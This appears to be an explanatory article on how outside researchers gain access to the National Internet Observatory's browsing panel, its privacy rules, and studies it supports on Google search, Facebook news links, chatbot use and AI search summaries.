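Outside researchers have to apply for access, analyse participants' records on the Observatory's servers rather than download them, and submit each result for review before they can take it away. A political scientist could use the records to study, for example, what Google shows people who search for senators' names.

### Applying for access

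Outside researchers first submit an interest form, and the National Internet Observatory sends them the application materials. It reviews applications on a rolling basis. Applicants take its self-guided ethics training and supply a certificate from their own university showing that they are trained in research on people. According to Quintana Mathé, everyone who works with the data, including colleagues who see only summary statistics, must take the ethics training and agree to a code of conduct.

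His proposal sets out the research question and method, and names everyone who would see the data or the results. Under the framework that Meyer and colleagues describe, he also has to justify each data element he requests. He could easily explain why he needs search terms, results and participants' political views, but he would struggle to justify requesting their answers about mental health. He must also describe how the risks and benefits fall on different groups. A careless finding about a religious minority, for example, could harm its members even if none of them had joined the panel.

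An official at his university then signs a data use agreement, which forbids him to try to identify participants, copy their data out, or link the data to other sources without written permission. The rule on linking could affect ordinary research, since political scientists often match the websites people visit with ratings of how reliable each site is. If he breaks the agreement, the Observatory can expel him and report him to his funder or his IRB.

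The agreement is the slow part. Choffnes and Cambo warn in the SIGCOMM tutorial outline that the process can take "multiple months" because the university's lawyers have to handle the contract. The Observatory uses one standard text for all projects, which should help, but every institution involved has to sign, and one approved project has partners at five American universities. A delay of several months is tolerable for a professor with a long project, but awkward for a student or anyone studying an event in the news.

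The Observatory's ethics board reviews the proposal, sometimes in more than one round. It is unclear whether this is the outside advisory board, which cannot block a decision, or a separate group. According to *Studying social experiences online with the National Internet Observatory*, reviewers mainly consider the protection of participants, so approval is weak evidence of the research's quality.

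The National Internet Observatory's documents are inconsistent about who may apply to use its data. The Observatory tells participants in its FAQ that journalists can apply for access, and its 2022 terms of service also allow "journalistic purposes". But the 2026 call for proposals is open only to researchers from academic institutions. The list of approved projects contains no news organisation, although it includes two projects from Truth Initiative, an American anti-smoking charity. Participants have therefore agreed to wider access than the Observatory now offers.

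### Working in the enclave

Once the Observatory approves the project, the political scientist logs in to a secure enclave, a controlled computing system at Northeastern, and runs his code on the data there. He can use only the data his project needs. Staff monitor the system for attempts to copy data out, and they can audit a project at random or when they suspect something.

When a researcher has a graph or table for a paper, a reviewer checks that it fits the approved project and does not reveal anything about an individual. The main rules, according to Quintana Mathé's slides, are that each result must come from at least 30 participants and that screenshots are forbidden. The 30 participants must be counted before any weighting. Otherwise, a researcher who counted each older participant about three times, to correct for their shortage in the panel, could reach 30 with only ten people.

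A minimum group size does not protect privacy by itself, because someone can compare overlapping groups. Suppose the political scientist exports the average daily time spent on health websites for two groups. The first group's 31 people average 20 minutes, and the second group, 30 of those same people, averages 18. Both groups are large enough, but their totals are 620 and 540 minutes, so the person missing from the second group spent 80 minutes a day. If he knows that he left out the only participant over the age of 80, he has learned how much time that person spends on health websites.

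Even if he rounded both averages to the nearest minute, the missing person's time would be somewhere between about 50 and 110 minutes, which is still heavy use. The Observatory therefore requires researchers to explain how their groups are related, so that a reviewer can spot the overlap. This works if the reviewer has both results, but if two teams each exported one of the averages, neither table would look suspicious. Quintana Mathé does not say whether reviewers compare results across projects.

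These rules limit what researchers can publish. For example, the panel has so few older Hispanic participants that a researcher probably could not publish a separate figure for them.

### The data on offer

Researchers do not normally start from raw web pages. The Observatory's staff turn the pages into data products, which are cleaned and structured datasets on one kind of activity. In May 2026 the National Internet Observatory listed three kinds as open to applications:

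- The time participants spent on each web page, which researchers can link to demographics.
- Google and Bing searches, including the search terms, results, advertisements and AI-written summaries.
- Participants' conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini in a web browser.

The Observatory had yet to release data on mobile apps, social media and the links people followed from one page to another. The August workshop description refers to the app and social media data as if researchers could already use them. The Observatory may have released these data over the summer, or the organisers may have been describing everything it collects.

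The political scientist can learn from the open products what Google showed a participant and which pages she spent time on. But without link data, he cannot always be sure that she reached a page through Google, because she might have opened a bookmark a minute after searching. Lazer's lab relied on link data for the most interesting results it has presented so far.

### The Google study that came first

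Those results build on a study that lead author Ronald Robertson, then at Stanford University, published with Lazer, Wilson and colleagues in *Nature* in 2023. The study predates the Observatory's data. It is the expensive audit that Meyer and colleagues used as their example of what a shared panel could make cheaper.

The researchers asked volunteers about their politics and gave them a browser extension that saved their Google results and the links they followed. According to Scientific American's *People, Not Google’s Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan ‘Bubbles’ Online*, they collected data for three months before the 2018 midterm elections and nine months before the 2020 presidential election. Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge*, reports 102,114 search results from 275 participants in the first period and 226,035 from 418 participants in the second.

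Participants' politics had only a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan and unreliable news Google showed them, but a more consistent relationship with the links they followed. In both periods, people engaged with more unreliable news, and more news that matched their own politics, than Google had shown them. The researchers concluded that users' choices mattered more than Google's algorithm.

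The results differed by party and age. Strong Republicans engaged with significantly more unreliable news than strong Democrats, according to Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude*. People aged 65 and over saw slightly more right-leaning links than younger people, regardless of their politics. Yotam Shmargad of the University of Arizona, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that there might be algorithmic bias across age groups even if there was little across parties. But older people may search for different things, which would produce the same pattern without algorithmic bias.

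### Repeating it with the Observatory's data

Lazer's lab repeated the analysis with Observatory data from May 2023 to April 2024. For each participant, it compared the websites in their Google results, the websites they went to directly from Google, and all the websites they visited. Quintana Mathé reports that the original findings held, both in the overall patterns and in the statistical significance tests. Strong partisans on both sides saw similar rates of partisan and unreliable news on Google, but differed in the links they followed and the websites they visited.

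The replication used about three times as many people as the original, which is roughly 1,250 if compared with the 2020 group alone, or up to about 2,100 if compared with both groups together. It also covered a full year, most of it well before the height of the 2024 campaign, so election season alone probably doesn't explain the 2023 result.

The lab took a few weeks, compared with several years for the original study. This is the best evidence so far that shared data save money. The comparison is a bit generous, because the lab already had a research design to copy and the few weeks exclude the time spent building the Observatory and recruiting the panel. A better test would be how long an outside team needs to answer a new question, including the months spent waiting for lawyers.

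The replication is also not fully independent, because Lazer helped write the original paper and runs the lab that repeated the study. It used new participants, which is valuable, but they came from a panel that leans left and has too few older members. The results appear in presentation slides, with few exact figures.

### Google and Facebook

The lab then compared the news sites people reached from Google with those they reached from Facebook, which the original researchers could not have done with their Google data alone. Facebook was significantly more likely to lead people to unreliable news, and according to Quintana Mathé, the proportion was three times as high as for Google. News reached from Facebook was also more conservative on average, because of both extremely conservative and moderate users.

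On Google, extremely conservative users were much more likely than others to go on to unreliable sites, while on Facebook, unreliable news was spread more evenly between the extremely liberal and the extremely conservative.

The comparison covers only the links people followed, so it doesn't establish whether Facebook's algorithm promotes unreliable news sources. Facebook might show more unreliable links, or its users might be more inclined to click on the ones they see. People also choose their Facebook friends and the pages they follow, whereas on Google they type a question. To separate these explanations, the lab would at least need to know which links Facebook displayed that people didn't click.

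The data come from web browsers, so they miss what people read in Facebook's phone app. Some of the groups are also small. The whole panel had only 255 extremely conservative active participants in late 2024, and fewer of them must have followed news links from Facebook on a computer. The threefold difference is large enough to take seriously, but the finer comparisons between political groups need a published analysis with margins of error.

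### What the comparison says about the algorithm

The Google result has a similar weakness, because what a person sees depends on what she types as well as on Google's algorithm. A woman who searches for a senator's name with the word "scandal" will probably get more partisan sites than one who types only the name. Google might also use a person's past clicks to decide what to show her.

People's clicks depend partly on Google, because they tend to choose links near the top. Imagine that 100 people get the same ten links, and 40 of them click the only partisan one, which is at the top. Partisan sites make up 10% of their exposure and 40% of their engagement. If only five people would have clicked the same link at the bottom of the page, most of that difference came from Google's ranking rather than a strong taste for partisan news. Researchers can give higher links more weight when they measure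 exposure, but they need to know how much position matters, and the cleanest way to find out is to move the links around.

The third measure, all the websites a person visits, includes sites that people reached through Facebook and other platforms, which have their own algorithms. A gap between someone's Google results and her overall reading therefore shows that Google was not her main source of partisan news, but not that she found the rest without an algorithm's help.

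The study is still fairly strong evidence against a large partisan filter bubble on Google. If Google gave Democrats and Republicans very different news, their search results should have differed substantially, unless differences in what they typed happened to cancel this out. Wilson told Stening that Northeastern researchers had been looking for strong partisan personalisation since 2013 and had never found it. The evidence that users' own choices are the main cause of what they read is weaker.

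Passive observation is good for describing what people saw, which groups saw it and how this changed over time, but much worse at predicting what would happen if a company changed its algorithm. To predict that, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of a page. They could also run an audit that sends the same search from different accounts at the same time, so that any difference beyond random variation must come from the accounts. The Observatory could supply realistic searches for the audit.

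Approved projects by Northeastern researchers cover the temporary US ban of TikTok and the 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud computing service. Participants did not choose when these events happened, so researchers can compare their behaviour before, during and after. The researchers still have to rule out other causes of any change, such as a major news story in the same week.

### Chatbots and AI search

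Quintana Mathé also reports that 31.4% of participants with at least seven days of browsing data visited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Claude at least once between 1 January and 14 September 2024.

| Chatbot | Users | Visits | Visits per user | Average minutes on days of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1,166 | 37,314 | 32 | 86 |
| Gemini | 350 | 9,512 | 27 | 28 |
| Copilot | 162 | 623 | 4 | 1 |
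| Claude | 75 | 2,871 | 38 | 7 |

Claude had the fewest users, but they visited it slightly more often than ChatGPT's users visited ChatGPT. ChatGPT use generally fell with age, while Copilot use rose, perhaps because Microsoft builds Copilot into software that people already have. The 86 minutes for ChatGPT seems too high for a typical user. A few very heavy users could have pulled up the average, as could people who left the page open while doing something else.

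These figures are now useful mainly as a baseline. The panel overrepresents younger people, which probably raises the 31.4% figure, but the count covers only website visits, and leaving out phone apps would lower it.

Outside researchers are now much more interested in what people ask chatbots and what they do afterwards. By August 2026, the National Internet Observatory listed 53 projects, of which 39 had no Northeastern partner and more than half concerned AI. Researchers at Rutgers, New York University and Northeastern want to estimate what share of chatbot questions are really web searches, which would help show how much competition Google faces. A team at Purdue University is studying how people's conversations with a chatbot change after an update alters its memory and personality. The list gives the aims of these projects but not their findings.

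In a project called Privacy Sandstorm, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison are testing the privacy claims for Google's Topics API, which infers people's interests from their browsing for use in advertising. They are examining whether a person's interests are distinctive and stable enough to make that person recognisable. *Technical Report* (2025), which appears to come from the same project, lists the Observatory as a possible source of data alongside the browsing histories of 2,148 German volunteers from October 2018. The Observatory has followed people for much longer than that one month, which is an advantage for studying how profiles change.

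Other panels have already produced results on AI search. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) compared Google searches with and without an AI Overview, the summary that Google sometimes puts above its results. Users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

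This may well be bad news for websites that depend on Google for visitors, but Google does not add summaries at random. If it adds them more often to simple factual questions, many of those users would have left without clicking anyway. The researchers used statistical models to compare pages with and without summaries, but such models can adjust only for measured differences.

The study *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) follows 45,386 American households in Comscore's panel from October 2024 to July 2025. During that time, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to paying subscribers, then to free users with accounts, and finally to everyone. The researchers use this gradual release to estimate how gaining the feature changes people's use of ordinary search engines.

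Comscore's panel is more than 15 times the size of the Observatory's active panel, but the study's Comscore data contain the addresses of the web pages people visited, not copies of the pages, so they lack the text of AI summaries and chatbot answers. A researcher with Observatory data could check whether someone who stopped using Google for medical questions had begun asking ChatGPT the same things, and whether the answers were any good. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, plan to use the Observatory's data to study whether people check the information in AI summaries, which also requires the text of the summaries.

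An experiment would show more clearly how AI Overviews affect clicks. Agarwal, of the Indian School of Business, and a co-author at Carnegie Mellon University registered their study of the summaries as a randomised trial. Researchers running such a trial could hide the summaries from a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare how often each half visited other websites. The Observatory describes its extension only as a tool for recording what people see, so researchers who wanted to change the page would probably need new software and fresh consent.
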